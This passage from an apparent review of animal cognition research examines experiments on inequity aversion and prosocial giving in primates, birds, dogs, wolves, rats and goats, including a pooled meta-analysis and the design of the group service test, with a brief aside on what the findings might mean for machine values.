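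| Other American monkeys | 6 marmosets | 10 marmosets; 14 and 24 squirrel monkeys; 8 owl monkeys |
| Crows and ravens | 6 crows and 4 ravens | None on the list |
| Parrots | 9 Goffin's cockatoos, only for unequal effort | 4 kea; 28 birds of four other species |

The results don't match the species' evolutionary distance from humans. Gorillas and orangutans, which are much more closely related to us than any monkey is, did not object, while crows and ravens reportedly did. Parrots, which are exactly as distant from us as crows are, mostly did not object.

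The chimpanzee results also conflict with each other. Only males objected to unequal rewards in one study and only females in another, which is odd if sex affects how chimpanzees respond. When researchers divide a small sample in several ways, one subgroup will often show an effect by chance. The result for crows and ravens is also weak evidence, because it comes from a single experiment with ten birds.

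Researchers have also reported inequity aversion in rats, in experiments where the rats chose between two ways of dividing food instead of accepting or refusing one. This method avoids some problems with refusals, but it means that rats' scores can't be compared directly with chimpanzees' scores.

### Dogs and wolves

In 2009 Friederike Range and colleagues seated pairs of pet dogs from the same household side by side and asked each in turn for its paw. When one dog got sausage and the other got bread, the dog that got bread kept giving its paw. But when one dog got bread and the other got nothing, the unrewarded dog soon stopped. It stopped earlier, and showed more signs of stress such as yawning and lip-licking, than an unrewarded dog with no partner beside it.

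A second experiment with 32 new dogs showed the same pattern. In 2017, Jennifer Essler and colleagues found the same response in dogs and wolves that lived in packs and had learned to press a buzzer on command. Because the wolves also gave up sooner when only their partner was rewarded, dogs probably did not acquire the response through domestication.

However, a test in which pet dogs had to press a buzzer gave evidence against the idea that dogs object to unequal rewards. Unrewarded dogs gave up just as quickly alone as they did beside a rewarded partner, so they may simply have disliked working for nothing. The earlier tests also have a problem with their control, in which a dog worked alone. With food in view and no rival to eat it, that dog may have kept working because it thought it had a better chance of getting some. This would make the dog with a rewarded partner seem more offended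 than it was.

Ritov and colleagues left dogs out of their analysis because they wanted a yes or no for each offer, and most dog experiments count how many commands an animal obeys before it quits. They also excluded conditions in which the subject got no reward, which is where dogs have shown their clearest response. They acknowledge that the excluded studies often reported inequity aversion. At most, though, the dog studies suggest that dogs object to getting nothing while another dog gets something. They do not show the dislike of lower-quality rewards that Brosnan and de Waal reported in capuchins.

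### Pooling the evidence

There are many small studies with conflicting results, so it makes sense to combine them. Ritov and colleagues requested the original data from 30 eligible publications so that they could analyse individual offers instead of averaging published results. Their final dataset covers 23 studies, 18 species, 302 animals and 60,430 observations. Twenty of the 23 studies used token exchange.

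They analysed the data with logistic regression, which estimates how a condition changes the odds of a refusal. If *p* is the probability that an animal refuses, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the model is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *βx*

where *x* is 1 in the condition of interest and 0 otherwise. Raising *e* to the power *β* gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the condition multiplies the odds. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The researchers let both the baseline *a* and the effect *β* vary between species, studies and individual animals, so that a few very touchy monkeys could not pass for a general tendency.

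They ran this model on three comparisons. The main one, which they registered before collecting the data, compared trials in which a partner got better food, or the same food for less work, with all other trials. The second tested for disappointment by comparing trials in which better food was visible with trials in which it was not. The third used only trials in which better food was visible, to test whether animals refused more when a partner was actually treated better.

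| Comparison | *β* (95% interval) | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Refusal rate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | 1.29 (0.97 to 1.72) | 12.6% (9.7% to 16.1%) |
| Better food on show | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | 1.67 (1.11 to 2.60) | 15.7% (11.0% to 22.4%) |
| Partner treated better, beyond the effect of food on show | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | 1.00 (0.68 to 1.41) | 10.0% (7.0% to 13.6%) |

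The last column is an illustration. It shows what each odds ratio would mean for an animal that normally refused one offer in ten.

Only the sight of better food had a statistically significant effect. Animals refused somewhat more often when a partner did better, but the better food they saw in those trials can explain this. When Ritov and colleagues compared only trials in which better food was visible, the estimated effect of inequity was almost exactly zero.

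However, the interval around that zero is wide, and is compatible with unfair treatment raising the odds of refusal by 41% or lowering them by about a third. So the analysis does not prove that animals are indifferent to what others get, and "no evidence" in the paper's title is accurate. But the analysis is strong evidence against a large general effect. In the 2003 experiment, refusals rose from 5% to 40%, an odds ratio of nearly 13. The average odds ratio across species is very unlikely to exceed 1.72, even before accounting for disappointment.

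An average across species could hide an effect in one of them, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the species in which someone had reported inequity aversion. They again found no significant effect. In separate analyses of the two most-studied species, the odds ratio for a better-treated partner was 0.93 in chimpanzees (0.53 to 1.67) and 1.45 in capuchins (0.75 to 2.66). These intervals are wide enough to include a moderate effect in either species, especially capuchins.

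Seven eligible studies are missing from the analysis because Ritov and colleagues could not get the data, but only one of them reported inequity aversion, so including them would probably not have changed the result much. The evidence for disappointment is less solid than it looks in the table, because the researchers had not registered that comparison in advance and it was not significant in chimpanzees or capuchins alone. They also could not tell whether the animals were disappointed in the food or in the person, since only two of the studies compared people with machines.

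### Did the experiments give animals a fair chance?

Brosnan thinks many of the negative results have other explanations. Capuchins and chimpanzees that were given food without working for it did not refuse food worse than their partner's. This may be because captive animals are used to unequal handouts, or because working side by side makes an animal treat its neighbour as a partner. This problem doesn't affect the meta-analysis, which included only conditions in which the subject had to do something.

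Brosnan reports that monkeys refuse only when their own reward is poor, and that hungry monkeys refuse less. She bases the point about hunger on *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity* (Schweinfurth and Call, 2021). High-ranking animals sometimes object more than low-ranking ones, and some researchers think animals object only when they sit side by side rather than face to face. Chimpanzees that had spent their whole lives in one group rarely objected, while those in a group formed in adulthood did. Because these were different groups, something other than familiarity could explain the result.

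Ritov and colleagues have a good answer to the points about hunger and food quality. If hunger had suppressed refusals, it should have hidden those caused by disappointment as well as those caused by a sense of unfairness, but the analysis did detect disappointment. This answer doesn't work for rank or familiarity, which could affect how animals respond to each other without changing how they feel about cucumber.

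Brosnan also points out that refusing food measures whether an animal will give up food to protest inequality, not whether it notices the inequality. She describes dogs that accepted worse rewards but afterwards spent less time near both the experimenter and the other dog. A monkey could likewise resent the other monkey's grape and still eat its own cucumber. Willingness to give up food still matters in itself for comparing values, because values guide choices. An animal that notices unfairness but never acts on it does not value fairness in that sense.

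She argues more broadly that human fairness grew out of simpler behaviours that other species share. She looks for these precursors and does not expect a monkey to have a full sense of fairness, just as one would not expect the first feathered animals to fly. For example, chimpanzees scream for support when a bully tries to take their food, and others come to help. In several species, powerful animals break up fights without taking sides, even when their own relatives are involved. She suggests that a dislike of unequal rewards evolved because it helps an animal recognise and avoid partners who take too much.

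That history is plausible, but it doesn't imply that other animals compare their rewards with each other's. A chimpanzee can object to theft without caring whether its neighbour has more. If inequity aversion evolved to protect cooperation, cooperative species should show it. The species reported to show it are all cooperative, according to Ritov and colleagues, but together they showed no significant effect.

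### Experiments since the meta-analysis

The most direct challenge to the meta-analysis comes from Radovanović and colleagues, who tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo with the same token exchange that Bräuer and colleagues had used in 2009. They kept grapes in view in both the equal and unequal conditions, so the sight of grapes could not explain a difference between the two. They added the bonobo data from 2009, for a total of nine animals and 2,027 trials. The odds that a bonobo would exchange its token were 3.25 times as high in the equal condition, where its partner got the same food, as in the unequal condition, where its partner got a grape.

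The 2009 study had reported no inequity aversion because it analysed bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans together. When analysed separately, its bonobos did respond to unequal rewards, as did the bonobos in the new study. However, unlike Ritov and colleagues' model, the new statistical model did not allow the effect of unequal rewards to differ between animals. With only nine bonobos, this makes the average effect look more certain than it is. The result did hold when Radovanović and colleagues left out any one pair.

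In this experiment a person still picked up a grape and gave it to the partner, so the bonobos might have been disappointed in that person. Radovanović and colleagues therefore also repeated Engelmann's experiment, with three bonobos receiving food from a person and three from a machine. If bonobos disliked inequity, both groups should have refused more when a partner was present, but only those fed by the machine did. The researchers say they have no plausible explanation, particularly because a person had handed out the food in their first experiment. The result counts against disappointment in the person, but three animals in each condition are too few to establish inequity aversion.

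Other researchers have tested whole groups instead of pairs, which is closer to normal life. Martínez and colleagues (2026) let 27 chimpanzees join a token exchange whenever they liked. The chimpanzees reacted negatively to unequal pay when their own food was poor, but rarely rejected medium- or high-value food. This could explain why earlier results varied, although better food is also less disappointing. The chimpanzees reacted more strongly when close companions were present. The bonobos, by contrast, had refused less often when their partner was one they often groomed, although Radovanović and colleagues warn that this result was unstable. Friendship may matter, but it is not yet clear whether it makes animals more or less likely to object.

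Brosnan and her colleagues also gave chimpanzees, capuchins, squirrel monkeys and owl monkeys worse food than their partners in only 25% or 50% of trials. None of them objected, according to Petrova (2026) in *Обезьяны проигнорировали единичные случаи несправедливости*, a Russian news report on the study. The chimpanzees and capuchins had reacted to constant inequity in earlier work, so perhaps primates overlook occasional unfairness when they and their partner are usually treated the same. But all four kinds of animal refused more often when they were alone than when they had a partner, which is hard to explain if they were refusing because of the partner. The researchers accept that refusals may be a poor measure. Petrova adds that capuchins tested in a group did refuse unequal pay, but very rarely.

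Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025) have since suggested another starting point for fairness in *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*. They propose that our ancestors first had expectations about how particular companions should treat them, and that these later evolved into expectations of fairness. Evidence from a sanctuary in Uganda fits the first step. Chimpanzees there could pull a rope to take a tray of pineapple away from another chimpanzee. They did so 61% of the time when the other was a friend and 70% when it was not, so they showed friends only slightly more restraint (Primatology.net, 2026, *Chimpanzees Stole Pineapple 61% of the Time From Friends, 70% From Strangers*). Friends also seemed to expect better treatment, according to Agencia SINC's *Los chimpancés roban menos comida a sus amigos que al resto*. However, an animal can have such expectations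 without any idea of equal shares.

### Children and adults

Human children object from an early age to getting less than others. Ritov and colleagues report that in every culture studied so far, children as young as four have given up a reward to reject a division that gave them less than another child. In many of these experiments, one child accepts or rejects a division of sweets between two children. If the child rejects it, neither gets anything.

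This game differs from token exchange in an important way. When a capuchin refuses cucumber, its partner keeps the grape, so the gap between them gets wider. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) proposed a standard model of inequity aversion in which someone who gets *x* while another gets a larger amount *y* has a satisfaction of

*x* − *α*(*y* − *x*)

where *α* measures how much they dislike being behind. Suppose cucumber is worth 1 and a grape is worth 3. A monkey that accepts the cucumber has a satisfaction of 1 − 2*α*, and one that refuses it has −3*α*, which is always lower. So an animal that only wanted to reduce inequality would eat the cucumber, however strongly it disliked being behind. A child who rejects the sweets gets 0 and so does the other child. With the same numbers, the child should reject them if *α* is greater than one half.

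Refusing the cucumber therefore makes sense only as a protest or as an attempt to get better treatment next time. This makes the task a strange test of inequity aversion, and might make animals look less fair-minded than children. But the choice of task does not seem to explain the whole difference between people and other animals. Ritov and colleagues cite two studies, one of adults and one of children, in which people took tests like those used with animals, and their response to a partner's better reward went beyond disappointment. In 2015, researchers gave six capuchins buttons to accept or reject a division of food and found no inequity aversion, though the sample was small.

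Human societies differ more over advantageous inequity, where the objector has more than someone else. Peter Blake and colleagues (2015) played the sweets game with children in seven societies. Children in all seven came to reject getting less by middle childhood, but children in only three came to reject getting more, and they did so at a later age. Nautilus' *Was the Golden Rule Born in the Mind of a Monkey?* notes that young children resemble other primates in this respect, with three- and four-year-olds readily protesting when they get less but rarely when they get more.

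Younger children may expect fairness before they practise it. *The Altruism Prioritization Engine* (2025) cites evidence that infants expect equal divisions as early as four months. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* (2025) reports that adults can acquire an aversion to being better or worse off than others by learning what other people prefer. Some dislike of being worse off seems to develop almost everywhere, while concern about being better off depends more on where someone grows up and whom they learn from. This pattern would fit shard theory better than a theory that fairness is entirely genetic.

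People also judge unfairness differently from how other primates seem to. Brosnan notes that people often accept an unequal result if they think the procedure was fair, but she knows of no evidence that procedure matters to other primates. People reject unfair offers even when a lot of money is at stake, whereas monkeys seem willing to refuse only food they don't much want.

### A gap without a visible slope

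On present evidence, people differ from every other species that researchers have tested for inequity aversion. The distance hypothesis also predicts that chimpanzees are more like us than capuchins are, and that capuchins are more like us than crows are. The separate estimates for chimpanzees and capuchins suggest that capuchins are more like us than chimpanzees are, but the intervals overlap so much that either order could be true.

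The meta-analysis could not have settled the matter, because Ritov and colleagues set out to estimate an average effect, not how the effect changes with evolutionary distance from humans. Their 18 species are ten primates and eight birds, which leaves a wide gap in distance between the monkeys and the birds. Dogs and rats fall in that gap, but researchers have mostly tested them in other ways. To find out whether the response to inequity weakens with distance, someone would need to give the same task to animals across the whole range.

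If the bonobo result holds up, the gap between humans and other animals will be smaller than it now appears. It would not be enough to show that the effect grows stronger in species more closely related to humans, since chimpanzees are as close to us as bonobos are and their pooled results show no such effect. A difference between the two apes would have to come from something that changed after their lineages split, such as bonobos' greater tolerance of each other.

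It also matters why other animals don't object. To resent a partner's grape, a monkey has to keep track of both monkeys' rewards, compare them, and realise that the experimenter could have treated both monkeys the same. Ritov and colleagues suggest that some species may lack the memory or reasoning for this, but chimpanzees do seem able to consider alternative possibilities, so they may simply care less. We would have found a difference in values only if the animals can make the comparison but care less about it. If they lack the memory or reasoning, we have little reason to expect the same indifference from a machine that can easily make the comparison.

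## Giving and helping experiments within single species

An animal that doesn't mind getting less than its neighbour may still want the neighbour to eat. Fairness experiments reveal little about this, because a monkey that refuses its cucumber does nothing for anyone else. Other experiments let an animal feed a companion or help it out of difficulty. Chimpanzees and bonobos make the best test case because they are equally distant from humans. The distance hypothesis therefore predicts that both should do well and gives no reason to expect one to be kinder. Researchers have concluded in some studies that each species is generous and in others that it is indifferent.

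### How the tests work

In a prosocial choice test, an animal pulls one of two trays. Both bring it the same food, but one also brings food to a partner. Giving costs nothing extra, so even a mild preference for feeding the partner should affect the choice. An animal might also pick the generous tray just because it holds more food, so researchers repeat the test with the partner absent or with its side blocked. The measure of giving is the difference between the two:

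P(generous tray when the partner can eat) − P(generous tray when the partner cannot eat)

In one experiment, bonobos chose the generous tray about 79% of the time, but they chose it about 84% of the time in the control, so the result is not evidence of kindness. Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* that earlier training had led these bonobos to favor the side with more food.

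The test is harder than it looks, because the animal has to keep track of three pieces of food and work out who can reach each one. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* notes that many researchers let their animals experience the outcomes without checking that the animals understood them. Young children often fail too. In *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, Sauciuc and Persson (2023) describe studies in which children of four and five did not favour the generous option. In another study, two-year-olds favoured it only if the adult beside them said she wanted the food. In a third, children between three and eight chose it in 59% of trials when another child was present and 50% when none was. Most of these children presumably cared about other people in daily life, so an ape that fails the test may care about others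 too.

In a targeted helping test, one animal has a problem that only another can solve. A peg on the helper's side may hold the other animal's door shut, or the tool that animal needs may lie in the helper's cage. To help on purpose, the helper has to recognise what the other animal is trying to do. But as with the marmosets' feeding board, curiosity or habit could produce the same action, and a partner that rattles a door draws attention to it, so an ape may open the door without meaning to help. Researchers call help proactive when an animal offers it unprompted and reactive when it responds to another's request or signal of need. An animal may give reactive help out of kindness or to stop the begging.

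In a transfer test, one animal can hand another some food, a tool, or a token that the receiver can exchange for food. One version of the choice test also uses tokens, with each colour standing for a different division of food. Apes rarely hand over food. According to Sauciuc and Persson, active giving typically makes up only 1–4% of the food sharing observed in chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. More often, the owner lets another ape take some. Kopp and colleagues count this as sharing only if the owner could have kept the food and meant to let it go, and they suggest checking whether owners are selective about whom they tolerate and when.

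### Chimpanzees

The argument that chimpanzees are indifferent to others' welfare began with choice tests. In 2005 Joan Silk and colleagues found that the position of the food affected chimpanzees' choices but the presence of a partner did not. In a 2006 experiment by Keith Jensen and colleagues, chimpanzees mostly chose the board that put food within a neighbour's reach, but they did the same when the neighbouring cage was empty.

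Sauciuc and Persson object that such tests made generosity difficult. Partners sat about three metres away behind double barriers, and in one experiment the chimpanzees had to push food away from themselves to give it, which apes are reluctant to do. In 2011 Victoria Horner and colleagues put the partners in adjacent rooms and let chimpanzees choose between tokens. The chimpanzees favoured the token that fed both animals, and harassment by the partner made them less generous, so they were probably not just giving in to pressure. But Tennie, Jensen and Call point out in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* (2016) that the food came in wrappers, and that the chimpanzees may simply have learned to like the sound of unwrapping. The experimenters also did not check that the animals understood the tokens.

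Targeted helping tests have given more encouraging results. Chimpanzees have handed objects to people who were reaching for them, unlocked doors for other chimpanzees and passed them tools. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* (Nolte and Call, 2021) compares three experiments in which chimpanzees helped in 50% to 80% of trials, although help virtually disappeared when the partner gave no sign of needing it.

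Tennie and colleagues doubted that these chimpanzees meant to help, so they built a test in which the same action helped some partners and hindered others. Six chimpanzees could release a wooden peg to unlock a box so that a partner in another room could shake food out of it, while for seven others, releasing the peg locked the box. At first, the chimpanzees released the peg in 83% of trials when this helped the partner and 86% when it hindered the partner. Both groups then lost interest at about the same rate.

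This is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems. When Tennie and colleagues afterwards let the same chimpanzees walk round and collect the food themselves, those that needed to release the peg did so in only 25% of trials, and those that needed to leave it alone released it in 61%. They had not learned what the peg did by watching their partners, so they could not have used it to be kind or unkind. The second half of the experiment provides stronger evidence. After individual training, the chimpanzees clearly understood the peg, since they released it in 96% of trials when this got them food and never when it would have deprived them of food. With a partner at the box, they seldom released it, and did so no more often when this would help the partner than when it would hinder. But only 11 animals remained by then, and they had already spent 16 trials learning that the peg brought them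 nothing while a partner was at the box.

Alicia Melis, Jan Engelmann and Felix Warneken, who had run some of the earlier experiments, replied in 2018 that chimpanzee helping is real. Tennie's team then responded to them. Attraction to an object that a partner is handling does not explain every positive result, because in some of the tool experiments, as Nolte and Call note, the partner could not touch the tools.

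*Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger experiment at Chimfunshi, a sanctuary in Zambia where chimpanzees live in forested enclosures. The researchers installed a button that released fruit juice from a fountain about five metres away for as long as a chimpanzee pressed it. The chimpanzee pressing the button could not drink at the same time. Participation was voluntary, and the researchers did not assign partners. Each group had 26 or 27 two-hour sessions. The analysis covered the 29 chimpanzees that pressed the button at least three times. These chimpanzees pressed more often and for longer as the sessions went on, whereas Tennie's chimpanzees did the opposite. They also pressed more when the juice came out inside the enclosure than when it came out of a second fountain that no chimpanzee could reach.

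The chimpanzees may have pressed because they hoped to get a drink themselves. After 1,174 of 3,636 presses, the presser joined or moved toward those at the fountain within 30 seconds. The control doesn't rule this out, because moving the juice out of reach removed the presser's chance of a few drops as well as everyone else's drink. However, when the researchers excluded every press after which the presser approached the fountain, pressing still increased over the sessions. Van Leeuwen and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees behaved prosocially, in a broad sense that doesn't specify their motive.

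Chimpanzees may also give to return help they have received. In a 2017 experiment by Martin Schmelz and colleagues, chimpanzees gave up a quarter of their food for a partner that had earlier risked losing food for them.

### Bonobos

*Bonobos Share with Strangers* (Tan and Hare, 2013) reports an experiment at Lola ya Bonobo, a sanctuary in Kinshasa for orphans of the bushmeat trade. Each subject entered a room with a pile of food that it could have eaten alone. A groupmate and a bonobo from another group waited in separate locked rooms on either side, and the subject could let either of them in by removing a peg. Twelve of 14 bonobos let somebody in while there was still food to share, and they did so in 51 of 70 trials. Nine released the stranger first more often than the groupmate, and three did the reverse.

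The bonobos may have shared food to gain company. To test this, Tan and Hare kept the animals apart and gave the subject a rope that unlocked the other bonobo's way to some food. When the subject could also reach the food, and so would have had to share it, none of seven bonobos ever pulled the rope. Most of the earlier sharing therefore seems to have been a way to meet someone new.

But when the food was out of the subject's reach, ten bonobos unlocked the way for a stranger in 40% of trials, compared with 11.7% when the stranger was in a different room from which it couldn't reach the food. The stranger was next door in both cases, so its presence alone can't explain the difference. Pulling the rope didn't bring the stranger closer either. Tan and Hare used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make it easier to reach statistical significance,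 but this result would also have been significant in a two-tailed test.

In *Bonobos respond prosocially toward members of other groups*, Tan, Ariely and Hare (2017) made helping take more effort. They hung a piece of apple above a tunnel that only the recipient could enter. To drop it, a bonobo had to leave a toy, cross the room, climb two metres and pull out a pin while hanging by one arm. Sixteen bonobos did this for an unfamiliar neighbour in 28.1% of trials, compared with 6.3% when the neighbour could not get to the apple. They helped about as often when narrow bars stopped the recipient from reaching out to beg, so the help seems to have been proactive. The strongest remaining objection is that bonobos may find dropping an apple more entertaining when another bonobo scrambles for it. They did not drop it significantly more often when the recipient was already in the tunnel below, but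 Tan and colleagues could make that comparison for only nine of them.

Verspeek and colleagues found little evidence of giving in a group of 13 bonobos at a Belgian zoo, who could choose when to take part and with whom. Seven qualified for the prosocial choice test by picking the fuller tray when they could eat from both sides, which showed that they understood the trays. They chose the generous tray in 53% of trials when a groupmate could eat and in 49% when a screen blocked the food. The whole group also took the group service test. Groupmates got a grape eight times in 350 trials, each time from an adolescent female or one of two juvenile males.

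| What the bonobo could do | Bonobos tested | When a partner could benefit | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a stranger's way to food (Tan and Hare) | 10 | 40% | 11.7% |
| Unlock a groupmate's way to food (Tan and Hare) | 9 | 53.7% | 24% |
| Drop an apple for a stranger (Tan and colleagues) | 16 | 28.1% | 6.3% |
| Choose the generous tray (Verspeek and colleagues) | 7 | 53% | 49% |

Bonobos' preference for strangers can't explain the conflicting results, because those at the sanctuary helped groupmates too. Verspeek and colleagues suspect that age explains them. Most experiments that found generous bonobos used juveniles, adolescents and young adults, and young animals may find it harder to leave a handle alone when food is at the other end. If so, some of the apparent generosity in earlier studies was poor self-control. Verspeek and colleagues can't confirm this from their own data,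 because they couldn't run the control with the food blocked. Tan and colleagues found no effect of age, but they tested only juveniles and young adults.

The sanctuary bonobos also had a different history from the zoo bonobos and a different task. They could see another bonobo trying to get food that was of no use to the helper, while the zoo bonobos had to give away grapes in a group that wanted them. Adults in the zoo sometimes pulled the handle but let go before another bonobo could take the grape. Verspeek and colleagues suggest that they may have stopped once they saw that another bonobo would benefit, which would mean that they understood the task and chose not to give.

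### The two apes on the same task

Testing bonobos with a door and chimpanzees with a button tells us little about how the two species differ, because the tasks differ too. Nolte and Call gave six pairs of each species the same task at Leipzig Zoo. Both apes in a pair had a machine full of grapes, but only one had tools, and it could pass spare ones to its partner through the mesh. Bonobos passed 246 tools in total, only nine of them to partners that already had their own. All four female pairs of bonobos shared tools, but neither of the male-female pairs did. Among the chimpanzees, one mother passed her daughter a tool on two occasions, and no other chimpanzee passed any.

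The bonobos did better, but a lack of concern for others does not fully explain why the chimpanzees failed to help. They helped no more in a version where neither ape could eat unless the partner got a tool. Nolte and Call suggest that the chimpanzees may have seen the task as a competition in which the partner would take all the grapes.

Another possible explanation for the bonobos' generosity is that they were just responding to begging. They were more likely to pass a tool when the partner pushed its fingers through the mesh, and they passed tools at random until the right one got through. But the chimpanzees' partners begged about as much, without success. The sex of the pairs also differed, with four all-female pairs among the bonobos and two among the chimpanzees. In an earlier experiment, neither species passed tools to a partner in need.

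### Dogs, wolves and ravens

Pet dogs that could pull a tray to feed another dog did so more for a familiar dog than for a stranger, according to a 2015 study by Mylène Quervel-Chaumette and colleagues. Animals may do more of whatever they are doing when they have company, but this doesn't explain the difference because the donor had company in both cases. Donors also pulled for their own food with the other dog next door, whether or not they knew that dog, so it is unlikely that strangers made them too nervous or distracted to pull. Dogs' generosity does depend on the task. Pahl and colleagues note that dogs also fed familiar partners when they could do it by touching a token, but not when they had to choose between locations.

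To test whether living with people had made dogs generous, Rachel Dale and colleagues gave a touchscreen task in 2019 to wolves and dogs that lived in packs under the same conditions. The wolves gave more food when a pack member could reach it than in a control where the pack member could not. The dogs showed no such difference. If the wolves had only enjoyed using the screen, they should have touched it as much in the control. The wolves did not give to wolves from outside the pack. The difference between wolves and dogs is the opposite of what we would expect if domestication had made dogs kinder to each other, and Dale and colleagues attribute it to wolves' greater reliance on cooperation. The pack dogs also differed from pet dogs, which belong to the same species and had passed similar tests.

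Ravens have mostly shown no interest in feeding each other. In 2013 Di Lascio and colleagues reported that ravens were indifferent to the gains of both raven and human partners. Two years later, Jorg Massen and colleagues found that young ravens generally didn't pass valuable tokens to other ravens when they had nothing to gain. However, the birds in these experiments may have been capable of caring but not understood the task or found it natural. Azure-winged magpies reliably deliver food in the group service test, but *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* reports no sign of generosity when they had to transfer tokens. If magpies' results can change that much with the task, ravens' failures with trays and tokens are weak evidence of indifference.

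### Rats and goats

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues put pairs of rat cagemates into an arena, with one of each pair shut in a narrow tube. The free rat could open the tube by pushing its door. Over 12 days, 23 of 30 rats learned to free their cagemate, while only 5 of 40 learned to open the door in control conditions such as an empty tube or one with a toy rat. When a second tube held chocolate, rats opened both and often left some chocolate for the other rat.

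The strongest rival explanation is that a rat opens the door because it wants company. Ben-Ami Bartal's team tested this and found that rats kept opening the door even when this released the trapped rat into a separate space. But a rat might do so out of habit if opening the door had previously brought it company. In 2014, Alan Silberberg and colleagues varied the order in which rats experienced the two outcomes and concluded that a desire for social contact could explain the rescues. The original controls therefore show that the free rat responded to the trapped rat, but not that it responded to the trapped rat's distress.

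Later work by Ben-Ami Bartal's team bears more directly on where such behaviour comes from. Rats freed strangers of their own strain but not of an unfamiliar one. Rats raised from birth among another strain freed strangers of that strain but not of their own, so upbringing rather than genetic similarity determined whom they helped.

Most of the goats' pushes looked selfish, but Pahl and colleagues found that goats stayed on the platform longer during the pushes labelled "prosocial". They suggest that these goats may have been waiting for the other to eat. But a goat that stays longer also gives its partner time to finish the food, and so has less reason to run for it afterwards. The number of pushes per goat ranged from 28 to 351 over the whole experiment. By the study's measure, six goats behaved mostly selfishly, one mostly prosocially, and three fell in between. The experiment had twelve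 goats in two groups, and ten learned to use the platform, so the sample is too small to show what goats in general value.

### Groups of the same species

The four groups of chimpanzees with the juice button lived in neighbouring enclosures with the same staff and climate, but behaved differently. One group never took part. Of the three that did, the smallest, with 11 members, gave juice at a higher rate than the other two. The medium-sized group was the least tolerant. Its members favoured relatives more and fought more around the fountain, and a larger share of their presses came when nobody was there to drink.

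To measure social tolerance separately, van Leeuwen and colleagues tipped peanuts into each enclosure and counted what proportion of the group gathered within a metre of them. In the two more tolerant groups, presses more often benefited another chimpanzee, and benefited more chimpanzees at once. This may be partly because more animals in a tolerant group can stand at the fountain without a fight, so even a chimpanzee that pressed at random would benefit more of them. Tolerance also doesn't explain the rate of giving very well, since the largest group was tolerant but gave no more often than the intolerant one. With only three groups, it is hard to say what caused the differences, but they were large enough that whether chimpanzees seem generous depends on which group is tested.

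van Leeuwen, Staes and colleagues (2023), in *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees*, then compared tolerance at food in 225 apes from seven bonobo and nine chimpanzee groups. On average, 34% of a group fed together in both species. Some bonobo groups were more tolerant than some chimpanzee groups, and some were less. Groups differed strongly even after the researchers took account of their size, age, relatedness and sex ratio, whereas knowing the species added nothing once they knew the group. An ape's group already tells you its species, though, so that last result is less informative than it sounds. The matching averages are better evidence, although they are uncertain enough to allow a moderate difference either way.

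The 2023 study measured which apes eat beside each other, but an ape can tolerate another beside it without ever giving it food. The study used peanuts in sanctuaries and a different test in zoos, so the higher tolerance in sanctuaries may be due to the method. It covered only members of the same group. Wild chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups, which nobody has seen bonobos do, so the two species may still differ a great deal in how they treat strangers.

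If groups differ this much, testing more animals from one group won't give a reliable score for the species. Suppose the average score of a chimpanzee group typically differs from the species average by *σ*, and the same is true of bonobos. If researchers test *k* groups of each, the difference they find between the species will typically be off by

*σ* × √(2/*k*)

even if they measure every group perfectly. With *σ* at 10 percentage points and one group of each species, the typical error is 14 points. With eight groups of each, it falls to 5. Nolte and Call had one zoo group per species, so they could not separate the difference between bonobos and chimpanzees from the difference between those two groups.

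Kaufhold and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Why intergroup variation matters for understanding behaviour*, propose that researchers treat a result from one group as a fact about that group, and test at least one more before generalising. They expect groups to differ more in what they tend to do than in what they are able to do. Values concern what animals tend to do, so they should vary more between groups than memory or reasoning. Results can also depend on the task. Capuchin monkeys have given food to partners in some choice tests, but *Insights into Intraspecies Variation in Primate Prosocial Behavior* reports that they showed no preference for doing so on a touchscreen.

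All this makes a single score for "chimpanzee values" unreliable, but it isn't evidence against the distance hypothesis. Random error in the scores makes any real relationship between distance and generosity harder to see. If chimpanzees score below marmosets or magpies, it may be because distance doesn't matter, or because the researchers happened to test an ungenerous group of chimpanzees.

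## The same giving test across primates, crows and parrots

A fair comparison between species needs one task that many of them can do. The group service test comes closest to this, since researchers have given it to more than 25 species of primates and birds with similar training and controls. If the distance hypothesis is right, chimpanzees should score close to humans, marmosets lower, and crows and parrots lowest.

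### How the test runs

Before the primates in Burkart and colleagues' version can feed anyone, they have to learn how the sliding board works. The experimenters first fix the board against the mesh so that any animal can take food from the bowl. On each of two days they then offer 35 pieces, one at a time, and record who gets them. This is their measure of social tolerance, which they summarise with an evenness index:

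*J′* = −(Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*) / ln *n*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the food that animal *i* gets and *n* is the number of animals. The index is 1 if every animal gets the same amount and 0 if one animal gets all the food. In a group of four where one animal gets 70% and the others get 10% each, it is 0.68.

Next, the experimenters release the board and put the food near the handle. To get the food, an animal has to pull the board, hold it with one hand and take the food with the other. Each animal has to do this at least seven times before the experimenters move the food to the far end, where a pull can feed only another animal.

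The test sessions alternate with the empty-bowl sessions. A motivation trial follows every fifth regular trial, with food again placed beside the handle for whoever pulls it. If the animals pull in these trials but not when only a neighbour would eat, they have not just lost interest in the food. Groups that still deliver food in more than 40% of trials in the last session go on to the blocked control, where nobody can reach the food.

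The score counts only deliveries by animals that pulled significantly more often in the test than with an empty bowl. With 70 trials in each of the two scored sessions, the formula for primates is

score = 100 × (deliveries by those animals) / 140

This score is for the group, not an average of its members, so a group can reach 100% whether one animal does all the pulling or everyone takes turns.

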